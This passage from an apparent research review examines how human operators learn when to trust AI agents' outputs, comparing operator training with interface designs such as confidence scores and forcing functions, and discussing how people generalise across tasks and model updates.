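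Practice is a more promising explanation for the French workshop's success. Pupils predicted how well a prompt would work and soon saw the chatbot's answer, so they got some of the feedback that made people better at judging an AI in the graded-practice experiments. Puppart and Aru's students read about errors but never tried to find one until the test. But the workshop was also longer, took place in class and affected different outcomes, so we can't credit practice alone.

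The content of a lesson probably matters too. An operator who learns where an AI makes mistakes can be strict in those places and lenient elsewhere, while learning only that it makes mistakes gives no reason to doubt one output more than another. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions about duplicate records, of which 80 are sound and 20 unsound. Twenty-five of the decisions involve two customers with the same name, and 15 of those are unsound. An operator who rejects all 25 without looking any further into the records accepts 70 of the 80 sound decisions and 5 of the 20 unsound ones, for a d′ of about 1.82. An operator with only a general warning who rejected 25 decisions at random would have a d′ of zero.

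Some experiments support this reasoning. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Cabrera and colleagues found that describing where an AI tended to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three kinds of task. *Warnings and Endorsements* examined how people use an AI's predictions when some cases lie outside the range of its training data. Warnings and endorsements together brought people's predictions 49% closer to the best possible ones. Chiang and Yin's caution about unfamiliar data was similarly specific. Puppart and Aru's text was broader, and its readers were no more likely than the other students to report having learned about ChatGPT's limits.

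Instruction can also make people more trusting without improving their judgment. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) found that people followed both right and wrong recommendations more often when they received information about a system's training data, design or performance. People may trust an AI more after learning how it works and less after seeing examples of its failures. Puppart and Aru suggest that future lessons should cover the tasks a model does reliably as well as its weaknesses, though balance alone would not teach anyone to tell right answers from wrong ones.

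These studies support a narrower objection than the one critics began with. General information and warnings are unlikely to improve discrimination much, and may make people too strict or too lenient, depending on what the lesson emphasises. Some evidence suggests that specific information and practical exercises work better, but the workshop's encouraging result still needs to be tested in a randomised trial.

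### AI literacy and overconfidence

People who already know more about AI do seem to rely on it differently. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI because it was performing tasks they thought required human traits such as feelings and beliefs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that short videos can also change people's beliefs about AI's mental capacities. Puppart and Aru also cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely as those extremely familiar with it to choose the treatment an AI recommended.

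Neither finding shows that knowledgeable people judge AI better, since they may just accept less of its output, right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn's research, which Puppart and Aru also cite, is more favourable, as people with more background in AI tended to show less over-reliance and less under-reliance. But people who have studied AI for years probably also differ from others in education and work, so the comparison doesn't show what a course would do.

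A little knowledge might also make operators overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), an analysis of how people judge their own performance when they use AI, describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju. Those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted. A course that led operators to overestimate their expertise could therefore increase under-reliance, even if everything it taught about the AI was true. In the surveillance-game experiment in the previous section, people with AI experience predicted the agent's behaviour less well than people without any, which hints at this problem.

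But overconfidence doesn't explain the Estonian result very well. Students who read the full text became warier of ChatGPT but no more confident in their own puzzle answers, rating their confidence at 3.58 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for the other students. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also concludes that people who use AI can underestimate as well as overestimate their own performance, depending on the task and on how the AI presents its answers.

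Self-assessment is a poor test of whether training improves judgment, because people's reports of their AI literacy may not match what they can do. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a mismatch between self-reports and objective measures. In the French school, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI were almost uncorrelated with their scores on the science problems (r = .01). In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned about language models by playing the part of one rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 compared with 51.4). Yet trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both sets of materials discussed AI's limits.

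Firms often ask staff after a course whether they feel better informed. Puppart and Aru asked their students this before the puzzles began. Those who had read the full text were more likely to say they now knew how to use ChatGPT wisely, but they then rejected its correct answers at nearly twice the rate of the other students.

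## The case for changing the system and the procedure instead

Many designers would rather change the system than train operators to adapt to it. They think people accept bad work and reject good work largely because of what the screen shows them and when they have to decide. Suppose an operator gets a list of forty deleted customer records, with no sign of which deletions were doubtful and a single button marked "Accept". Even a well-trained operator could easily miss a mistake. A designer might have the system mark the doubtful deletions, or ask the operator to judge a few records before seeing what the agent did with them.

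A new design also reaches every operator at once, including new ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends changes such as opening statements about a model's goals and limits, an extra click at critical decisions, and fewer cues that make a model seem human. Some designs help even trained people, as the accuracy information and ratings did for the physicians in the previous section. But a design can fail in the same way as a warning, by reducing over-reliance only while increasing under-reliance.

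### Confidence scores

The most direct change is to show operators how likely each output is to be right. A developer can estimate this by having the system ask a language model the same question ten times. If eight answers agree, the system displays that answer with 80% confidence. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used this method because its scores matched the model's accuracy better than the model's stated confidence did. The developer can then check the scores against cases with known answers. If outputs marked 80% are right only 65% of the time, the display should show 65% instead.

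In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly confidence labels influence people. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered a puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles, the label matched the advice's accuracy, with high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. On seven, the labels were reversed, and the other five had a medium label.

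In the table, *automation bias* compares how often people gave up a right first answer when the AI was wrong with how often they kept it. *Conservatism bias* compares how often people whose first answer was wrong stayed wrong when the AI was right with how often they took its advice. Both are odds ratios, so a value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the right response.

| | Label matched the advice | Label did not match |
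|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Automation bias (over-reliance) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias (under-reliance) | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Both errors were less common with matching labels. Mismatched labels did the most harm by causing under-reliance, because people ignored good advice labelled "low" confidence. The labels seem to have shifted people's criterion for accepting advice from one puzzle to the next, making them lenient after "high" and strict after "low". This helps only if the labels reliably indicate which answers are right.

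An ordinary display probably couldn't achieve a 20-point gain. Fregosi and colleagues counted every confident mistake as miscalibrated, but even a perfectly calibrated AI gets about ten of every 100 answers wrong when it is 90% confident, and operators will tend to accept those wrong answers. The city-photograph experiment described earlier compared whole systems and found a smaller advantage for the well-calibrated one. Differences between the puzzles may also explain part of the result in the puzzle experiment, because everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order.

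### A first judgment before the advice

Designers can also change when people see an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, features that interrupt quick decisions so that people stop to think. One showed the AI's advice only on request. Another required people to decide before seeing the advice, then let them revise their decision. The third made people wait for the advice. According to the study *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), these features reduced over-reliance on AI more than simple explanations did.

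Operators who make their own judgment first can compare it with the AI's advice, and a disagreement shows them where to look. But they may still give in to wrong advice or fail to benefit from correct advice. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who had first answered correctly changed to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the AI was right, people who had first answered wrongly were still wrong in 281 of 481 cases (58%). Everyone answered alone first, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without that step.

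Delaying advice can also make people too reluctant to accept it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje and colleagues (2026) studied people deciding whether two images showed the same person. When the AI's advice was delayed and shown only selectively, people over-relied on it less but also disregarded correct advice more often. This looks more like a general reluctance to accept advice than a better ability to tell when it is correct.

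Operators seldom have their own answer to compare with an agent's finished work. A firm could therefore ask them to judge a sample before they open the agent's results, such as which of a dozen customer records are duplicates. Comparing the two sets of answers would show whether the operator and the agent were using the same idea of a duplicate. This would be close to the test of attributed understanding described at the start, but none of these experiments tried it.

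### Questions about an AI's plan

Other forcing functions give people something to work out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which people saw only part of an AI's explanation. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI's wrong suggestions.

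Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to supervising an agent. Many AI systems list the steps they propose to take, which gives the operator a chance to check whether the system has understood the request. In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the questions for their group, then rated it again and wrote feedback. There were four groups:

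- The assumptions group chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed.
- The what-if group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both sets of questions.
- The control group just clicked "Proceed".

Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and the difference between them was significant (p = .008). Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The choice of question therefore seems to matter, but it is less clear that asking either question is better than asking none. Under-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the control group, though none of those differences was significant. There was no sign that the assumptions question made people reject more good work.

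A further analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for the task and for participants' traits, seems to contradict this. In that analysis, the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy, 33% compared with 52% for the control group. People also did better on the faulty plans, whereas in the unadjusted results they did worse. Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had accidentally counted mistakes as correct answers. Adjusted accuracy would then be 67% with the assumptions question and 48% without it, which would be much stronger evidence that the question helps. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

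### Help that adapts to the operator's trust

A question that slows down a trusting operator may not help a suspicious one. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore varied the help according to how much each person trusted the AI at that moment. Laypeople answered 30 school science questions, and doctors made 30 diagnoses from written symptoms. For each problem, participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

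These ratings predicted the doctors' later errors well. Before the researchers added any help, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

When a participant's trust was 4 or less, the adaptive system added a few sentences supporting the AI's answer. This reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13 to 31%, depending on the task and on how well calibrated the AI was. When trust was 9 or 10, the system gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23%. The sum of the two error rates also fell in both cases, so participants weren't just exchanging one error for the other. Constant explanations were less useful, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

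The researchers then tried the method on the science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. The table covers cases in which the person and the model initially disagreed.

| | Same help throughout | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low (under-reliance) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high (over-reliance) | 56.4% | 42.4% |
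| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

A ten-second pause before the final decision reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low. The message was also untrue, because the AI did no extra reasoning, and operators who found that out might trust the system even less.

These aids work only if the system has a measure of the operator's trust. Participants rated their trust after every problem, which few operators would want to do all day. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier answers, but the estimates correlated with people's ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51 and were poor at detecting high or low trust. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, so their trust could follow the AI's actual performance. An operator who seldom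 gets such feedback may trust the AI highly for reasons less connected to its performance.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because earlier help could affect a person's later trust, so the people reporting low trust in one group may have differed from those in the other. And high trust isn't always a mistake. An operator who fully trusts an agent that is right 99% of the time has little need for arguments against its answers, as the researchers partly concede.

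### Costs, long tasks and removing the aid

Forcing people to think takes time and can annoy them. Buçinca and colleagues predicted that the more an interface reduced over-reliance, the less people would like it, and Ghosh and colleagues report that the earlier experiment found this trade-off. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent experiments, also concludes that users' engagement is valuable but has drawbacks. The questions about plans did not significantly increase the overall mental effort that people reported, but one of 12 people interviewed separately said that the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

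User ratings are a poor guide to which aids work. In the experiment on plans, people who answered both sets of questions rated them the most helpful, but their over-reliance was not significantly lower than other participants'. In the puzzle experiment, people rated the usefulness of the AI's advice at 2.48 out of 4 when it came with high confidence and 1.87 when it came with low confidence. Whether the confidence matched the advice made much less difference (2.21 compared with 2.09). A developer who chose the most popular confidence labels would therefore tend to make the AI look overconfident.

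The aids might also leave operators no better at judging an AI without them. The experiments on puzzle labels, AI plans and trust did not retest people without the aid, so nobody knows whether the gains would last. This matters less if operators always have the aid, but they may have to supervise a different agent that has no such display. Some aids may teach people something. Ghosh and colleagues cite later work by Buçinca and others in which explanations that compared the AI's choice with a plausible alternative improved people's own decision-making skills. Skill at the task would help operators check an agent's work, but it isn't the same as knowing when to trust the agent.

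Long tasks are harder to design for. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and one mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the whole job has only a 67% chance of being right. Every step would still have a reassuring score, so the display would also need a score for the whole job. Forced pauses also add up. A ten-second pause before each of 400 actions would add more than an hour.

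Checking a plan is quicker than checking every action, but it can miss mistakes the agent makes later. The plans Ghosh and colleagues tested had no more than six steps, and the researchers made sure every draft followed its plan. A real agent may write a sensible plan for removing duplicates, then fail to load the address column and delete the wrong records, and an operator who had checked only the plan would not know.

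### Training and design in one experiment

Trainers can accept most of the case for better design and still argue that operators must know how to read the displays. The dot task described earlier supports them, because participants needed practice with feedback to use even the standard AI's confidence scores well.

An experiment in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) compared training with design, using the same kind of guidance for both. The researchers first recorded when people chose to use an AI's answer and when the other choice would have been better. An algorithm grouped similar cases in which people tended to choose wrongly, and a language model described each group in plain words. One group might be photographs of quiet motorways at night. Each description came with a rule to use the AI's answer or ignore it.

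The participants' tasks were to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs and to answer multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants learned the rules in lessons. In each lesson, they judged an example, found out whether they and the AI were right, then read the rule and looked through similar cases. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Others had no lessons but saw the relevant rule on screen next to the AI's answer.

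| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no lessons or displayed rules | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With displayed rules | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

For traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = .042), and the displayed rules raised it by 4.2 points, which was not significant. The two differed by only 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.2, so this doesn't show that training worked better than design. But participants who had finished the lessons were faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph, compared with 8.7 for those who saw the rules on screen.

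Lessons made no real difference on the multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was about five points lower with the displayed rules, but not significantly so after correction for multiple tests (p = .10). The researchers suggest that lessons were unnecessary partly because GPT-3.5's explanations often included statements of uncertainty, which already helped people decide when to doubt the model. Combining lessons with displayed rules was no better than lessons alone on either task.

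The researchers reported overall accuracy without separating over-reliance from under-reliance, and they tested people straight after the lessons. Everyone also read a short summary of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, so even the comparison group had some instruction. Displayed rules are only one kind of design, and the researchers did not compare them with requiring people to make their own judgment first or with help that adapts to the user's trust. Before using either lessons or displays, a firm would have to find out where its operators wrongly relied on the agent or wrongly ignored it.

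## Whether lessons about one agent hold for other tasks and newer models

Operators will ask agents to do tasks they have never seen them do. Someone who has reviewed fifty clean-ups of customer records may have to decide whether to trust the same agent with invoices, and the developer may replace the agent with a new version next month. A lesson about an agent is much more useful if it carries over to other tasks and newer versions. Experiments suggest that people generalize from what they learn about an AI in fairly consistent ways, but that these ways work better for human colleagues than for AI systems.

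### How people generalise from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term *human generalization function* for the rule people follow when they see a model answer one question and judge whether it will answer another correctly. They write it b(x | x′, f), where f is the AI model, x′ is the question the person has seen it answer, and x is the other question. The value of b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer x correctly. Suppose an operator gives an agent a 60% chance of merging two supplier records correctly, then watches it merge two customer records correctly and raises the estimate to 75%. The value of b(x | x′, f) is then 0.75, which is 0.15 higher than the operator's earlier belief.

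These beliefs affect how well a model performs in use, because people decide what to give it. An ordinary benchmark averages a model's results over a fixed set of questions. In use, the set depends on what people think the model can do. If h(x | f) is the share of the model's work that consists of question x, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 when its answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then:

performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)), summed over all the questions

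A more capable model can therefore do worse if users overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who correctly sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, but may wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics and give it all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model answers all 100 of its questions correctly and the second answers 200 of its 300, so accuracy falls from 100% to 67%.

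The second model gives 100 extra right answers along with 100 wrong ones, so the user is worse off with it only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model is right on every question that another gets right, unless one of the models is always right or always wrong. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

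The researchers ran an online survey to learn how people generalise. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw a response to a different question, and revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks covering academic subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles, and the survey collected 18,972 pairs of estimates. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, since people learn nothing about a model's arithmetic from, for example, its correct answer about a television comedy. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's beliefs. It predicted that people would update more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time on average) than after a right one (32%).

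Sensible generalisations could still be wrong. In one case, the model Llama-2 70B correctly tracked three football players' positions through a series of swaps, and people became more confident that it would solve another puzzle about the same players. It failed the second puzzle, although the wording was almost identical. For an operator, this would count as near transfer, yet even careful reasoning from the first puzzle would not have predicted the failure. How far a lesson carries over depends on how consistent the agent is, as well as on the operator's skill.

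Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models by how well their answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, when right and wrong answers counted equally. It scored lowest, at 0.379, when wrong answers counted 99 times as much, which represents a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on a model. The much weaker Alpaca 7B scored highest under that weighting, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

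The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. With such heavy weights, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. The gap therefore means that people were only a point or two more confident in GPT-4 on the questions it failed than in Alpaca on the questions Alpaca failed. The comparison also covered only 500 pairs of questions and used BERT's predictions instead of people's stated beliefs.

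### The assumption that AI finds hard what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, give a reason for many of these errors, which they call *human projection*. People assume that a task that is hard for humans is also hard for an AI. In their model:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The number λ measures how much a person projects human difficulty onto the AI. Someone with a λ of 0 sees which tasks are hard for the AI itself, and someone with a λ of 1 goes entirely by what humans find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux also assume that people think of ability as a single quantity, so success at a hard task is strong evidence of high ability and failure at an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. Both assumptions usually work for people. For example, a bookkeeper who can untangle three years of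 accounts can also add up a column of figures.

The researchers tested their theory with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and did about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. But when 911 people estimated its chances of solving them, their estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest problems, which was too high, to about 65% on the hardest, which was too low.

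Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem and revised their estimate for another. A success raised the estimate more if the solved problem was hard for humans, by about 1.6 percentage points for every 10 points of difficulty. A failure lowered it more if the problem was easy, by about 0.8 points for every 10. In this test, ChatGPT's mistakes on easy problems were no more informative about its overall ability than its mistakes on hard ones.

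People may also expect an AI to be more uniform than a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Workers who got no feedback estimated that the AI had answered an average of 3.0 more questions correctly than they had, and the other person only 0.8 more, although the researchers had chosen AI systems that performed about as well as the human partners on each topic. Across the whole experiment, people expected the AI's performance to vary less between types of problem than a person's. An operator with this expectation would be too quick to assume that an agent that succeeded at one task will succeed at others.

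### Sixty rounds of practice

Graded practice taught people to read an AI's confidence in the dot task. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether experience would also correct projection. They divided their mathematics problems into two groups, labelled by colour and school level. The AI's success rate was the same in both groups, but the human rate differed.

| Success rate | Blue problems (grade school) | Green problems (high school) |
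|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen person | 78% | 23% |
| AI | 66% | 66% |

The best policy was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI. Participants practised on 30 problems of each colour. For each one, they chose a person or the AI to solve it, saw whether their choice succeeded, and earned three cents if it did. Finally, with more money at stake, they decided who should solve ten more problems of each colour.

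About half the participants worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. The others worked with the same AI, presented as a "black box" and described in impersonal language.

| Final decision | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both colours | 34% | 15% |
| AI for green problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

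Even after 60 rounds with feedback, a third of the people who worked with Morgan delegated everything to the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts such all-or-nothing decisions. Someone who projects fully and sees the AI beat people at high-school problems will conclude that it is more able than they are and must also beat them at grade-school problems.

However, sixty rounds were too few for participants to measure the AI's disadvantage on blue problems reliably. A participant who gave 15 blue problems to each side would have estimated the difference between them with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which is larger than the true difference of 12. Many people could have missed the disadvantage by chance, without projecting anything. The mistake also had little effect on the number of right answers. Giving the AI all 20 final problems would produce 13.2 right answers on average,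 compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 without using the AI at all.

The researchers assigned the Morgan and black-box presentations at random, so chance doesn't explain the difference between them. But the impersonal presentation also lowered people's expectations of the AI. Someone who trusted the AI less overall would first stop using it on blue problems, where it had no advantage, so general caution could produce much of the improvement. Two findings count against this explanation. The effect remained when the researchers adjusted for initial expectations. And by the end, black-box participants' estimates of the AI's success on blue problems no longer predicted their estimates for green ones, as one would expect if they were judging each kind of problem separately.

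In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box presentation also reduced full adoption, but it didn't increase the share of people making the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, because the colours did not yet come with school levels. If so, operators need an accurate idea of both human and AI performance before they can divide work between people and the AI. The gain in good decisions appeared only in the second sample of 117 people.

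Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that training could also reduce projection, but they varied only the presentation. Teaching operators that human difficulty is a poor guide to AI difficulty would resemble the general warnings that had little effect in other experiments. Operators would learn to stop using human difficulty to predict failures, but not what to use instead.

### Strange mistakes and easy mistakes

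Projection can also make people abandon a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions by finding the closest match in a library of answers that people have checked. When Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice about the wrong thing. For example, one parent asked which brand of car seat to buy. Advice about where in the car to install the seat would be as useless as advice about the best brand of baby food, but the baby food answer would seem much stranger, because a person could conceivably have mistaken the question for one about installation.

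The researchers collected five pairs of real exchanges. The two answers in each pair were about equally useless, but one misunderstanding seemed more reasonable than the other. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful answers followed by two failures. The strange failures lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and lowered their trust 75% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of participants who had seen strange failures chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others.

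The researchers also tracked whether people used Dewey over the next three weeks. Of those who had seen strange failures, 1.3% did, compared with 3.3% of the rest. These are only about 6 and 15 people, so the link choice is the more reliable result. The experiment shows that people react to how human a mistake looks. It is weaker evidence that they were wrong to do so, because two equally useless answers could still reveal different things about the system. But Dewey's users found most of its answers useful, so those who gave up on it probably missed out on some help.

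A later experiment did not find the same effect on reliance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the descriptions themselves. Each success paid 50 cents, and the rules made it best for participants to bid what the chance was worth to them.

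Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, but this difference was not significant (p = .161). On a questionnaire, however, people's expectations of how useful AI would be fell more after easy failures than after hard ones (p = .036), which agrees with the projection account.

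Anthis and colleagues suggest that *alignment* and *clarity* both matter. Alignment is how closely the tool's pattern of successes matches what people expected, and clarity is how certain people are about that pattern. A pocket calculator can't hold a conversation, but its abilities are so clear that people don't mind how unlike a person it is. In the diagram experiment, participants saw the tasks in order of difficulty or in reverse, so a run of failures on the easy tasks was about as clear as a run on the hard ones. A parent who saw Dewey recommend baby food had no such pattern to learn from.

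The two studies may not disagree. The diagrams had three to seven boxes, a much narrower range of difficulty than grade-school to high-school mathematics. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in bids runs from about −1 to +3 cents, and two extra failures lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. An easy failure could therefore have lowered bids as much as two extra failures did without the experiment detecting it. The average bid also doesn't show whether people learned where the tool failed, which is what an operator most needs to know.

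Bids also changed surprisingly little with the number of failures. A 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents, and a 50% chance is worth 25 cents. Bids differed by 6 cents, though the tool's record would justify a difference of up to 20 cents. Some caution is understandable, because participants' own descriptions might also have been at fault.

### Belief spillover between tasks

The survey of question pairs suggests that people judge an AI separately on unrelated subjects, but it showed them only one answer at a time. After a longer experience with an AI, people carry some of their opinion of it to the next task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) calls this *belief spillover*. In its experiment, 240 people used one simulated AI assistant for three tasks, ten times each. The assistant was right 30% of the time when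 checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did the tasks in different orders. Each time, they either let the assistant answer or answered themselves, then saw the right answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Suppose one operator rates an agent at 40% after watching it struggle with grammar, and another rates it at 85% after watching it do well with pictures. If 3 of every 10 points carry over, the low end of that range, their first estimates for travel planning would be about 13 points apart, although neither has seen the agent plan a trip.

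Generally optimistic people would give higher estimates in every task, which could look like spillover. Biswas and colleagues' statistical model allows for such differences, though perhaps not completely. The assistant's accuracy provides better evidence because the researchers set it. Its accuracy in one task predicted people's first estimate in the next, so experience in one task affected expectations in another. Accuracy had no further effect once the statistical model included people's final estimates.

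Biswas and colleagues treat any spillover between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. If agents that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, an operator should carry over some of what they have learned from one task to another. The researchers built an assistant whose accuracy in one task was unrelated to its accuracy in another, and participants could not have known this. Whether carrying over 30% is too much for real agents depends on how strongly their abilities are correlated across tasks.

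Participants also learned slowly within each task. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, required given each person's starting beliefs. An operator who brings the wrong expectation to a new task will therefore tend to keep some of it for longer than the evidence justifies. Participants also acted on their expectations, letting the assistant answer more often when they thought it more accurate and less often when they were confident in themselves.

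### When a new version replaces the old one

Changing the model can do more harm than changing the task, because the work looks the same and the operator may not know the model has changed. Suppose a developer releases a new version of an agent that makes 1,000 decisions about duplicate records, 200 of them about customers who share a name. The operator had learned, correctly, that the old version was unreliable on shared names and good at everything else. The operator therefore checked all 200 of those decisions, caught every mistake in them, and accepted the other 800.

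| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right on shared names (200 decisions) | 40% | 98% |
| Right on the rest (800 decisions) | 98% | 95% |
| Right overall | 86.4% | 95.6% |
| Mistakes the operator catches | 120 | 4 |
| Mistakes the operator accepts | 16 | 40 |

The figures are invented, but they show how an operator can get worse results from a better agent. The operator's old lesson now leads to under-attribution on shared names, where the operator checks 200 decisions to find four mistakes, and to over-attribution on the rest, where two and a half times as many mistakes get through. A firm could not detect this from accuracy figures alone. A developer could instead report *compatibility*, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. If compatibility were low, the firm would know that its operators' knowledge had gone out of date.

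Gagan Bansal and colleagues examined how updates affect teams of people and AI in 2019. Kelly and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that an AI that performs very well by itself can harm a team's results if people can't predict what it will do. They also cite evidence from Bansal and colleagues that people understand an AI's behaviour less well as its errors become more complicated and random. So an operator may find it harder to learn a new version's few irregular failures than the old version's single obvious one.

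Slow learning makes the problem worse. Suppose the operator thinks the agent gets 40% of shared names right, and holds that belief as firmly as ten observed cases would justify. The new version then handles ten in a row correctly. Under Bayes' rule, the estimate should rise to 70%. An operator who moved half as far, as Biswas and colleagues' participants did on average, would reach only 55%. Even 70% would be too low if the operator knew the version had changed, because the old failures should then count for less.

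An operator who stops giving an agent a certain kind of work learns nothing more about how well the agent does it. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, refusing to use an AI is therefore always a stable outcome, because a person who never sees it work gets no evidence to correct their pessimism. When the model is extended to an AI that keeps improving, people who expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI adopt it too late, and then use it even for tasks that humans still do better. Operators trained on an older agent might therefore rely too little on a newer one at first, and then too much.

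A poor experience with one agent may even affect people's willingness to use others. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and others in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones.

Operators can't assume that current models have lost the weaknesses of older ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four similar questions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the questions in a family. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to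 80.1 percentage points.

Some drop is to be expected, because a model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent tries will get all four right only about 89% of the time. The exam also uses questions selected because a failure on them would be surprising, so these rates don't describe ordinary office work. But an operator who sees an agent succeed in a single try at a task after an update has learned only that it can do the task, not that it will succeed every time.

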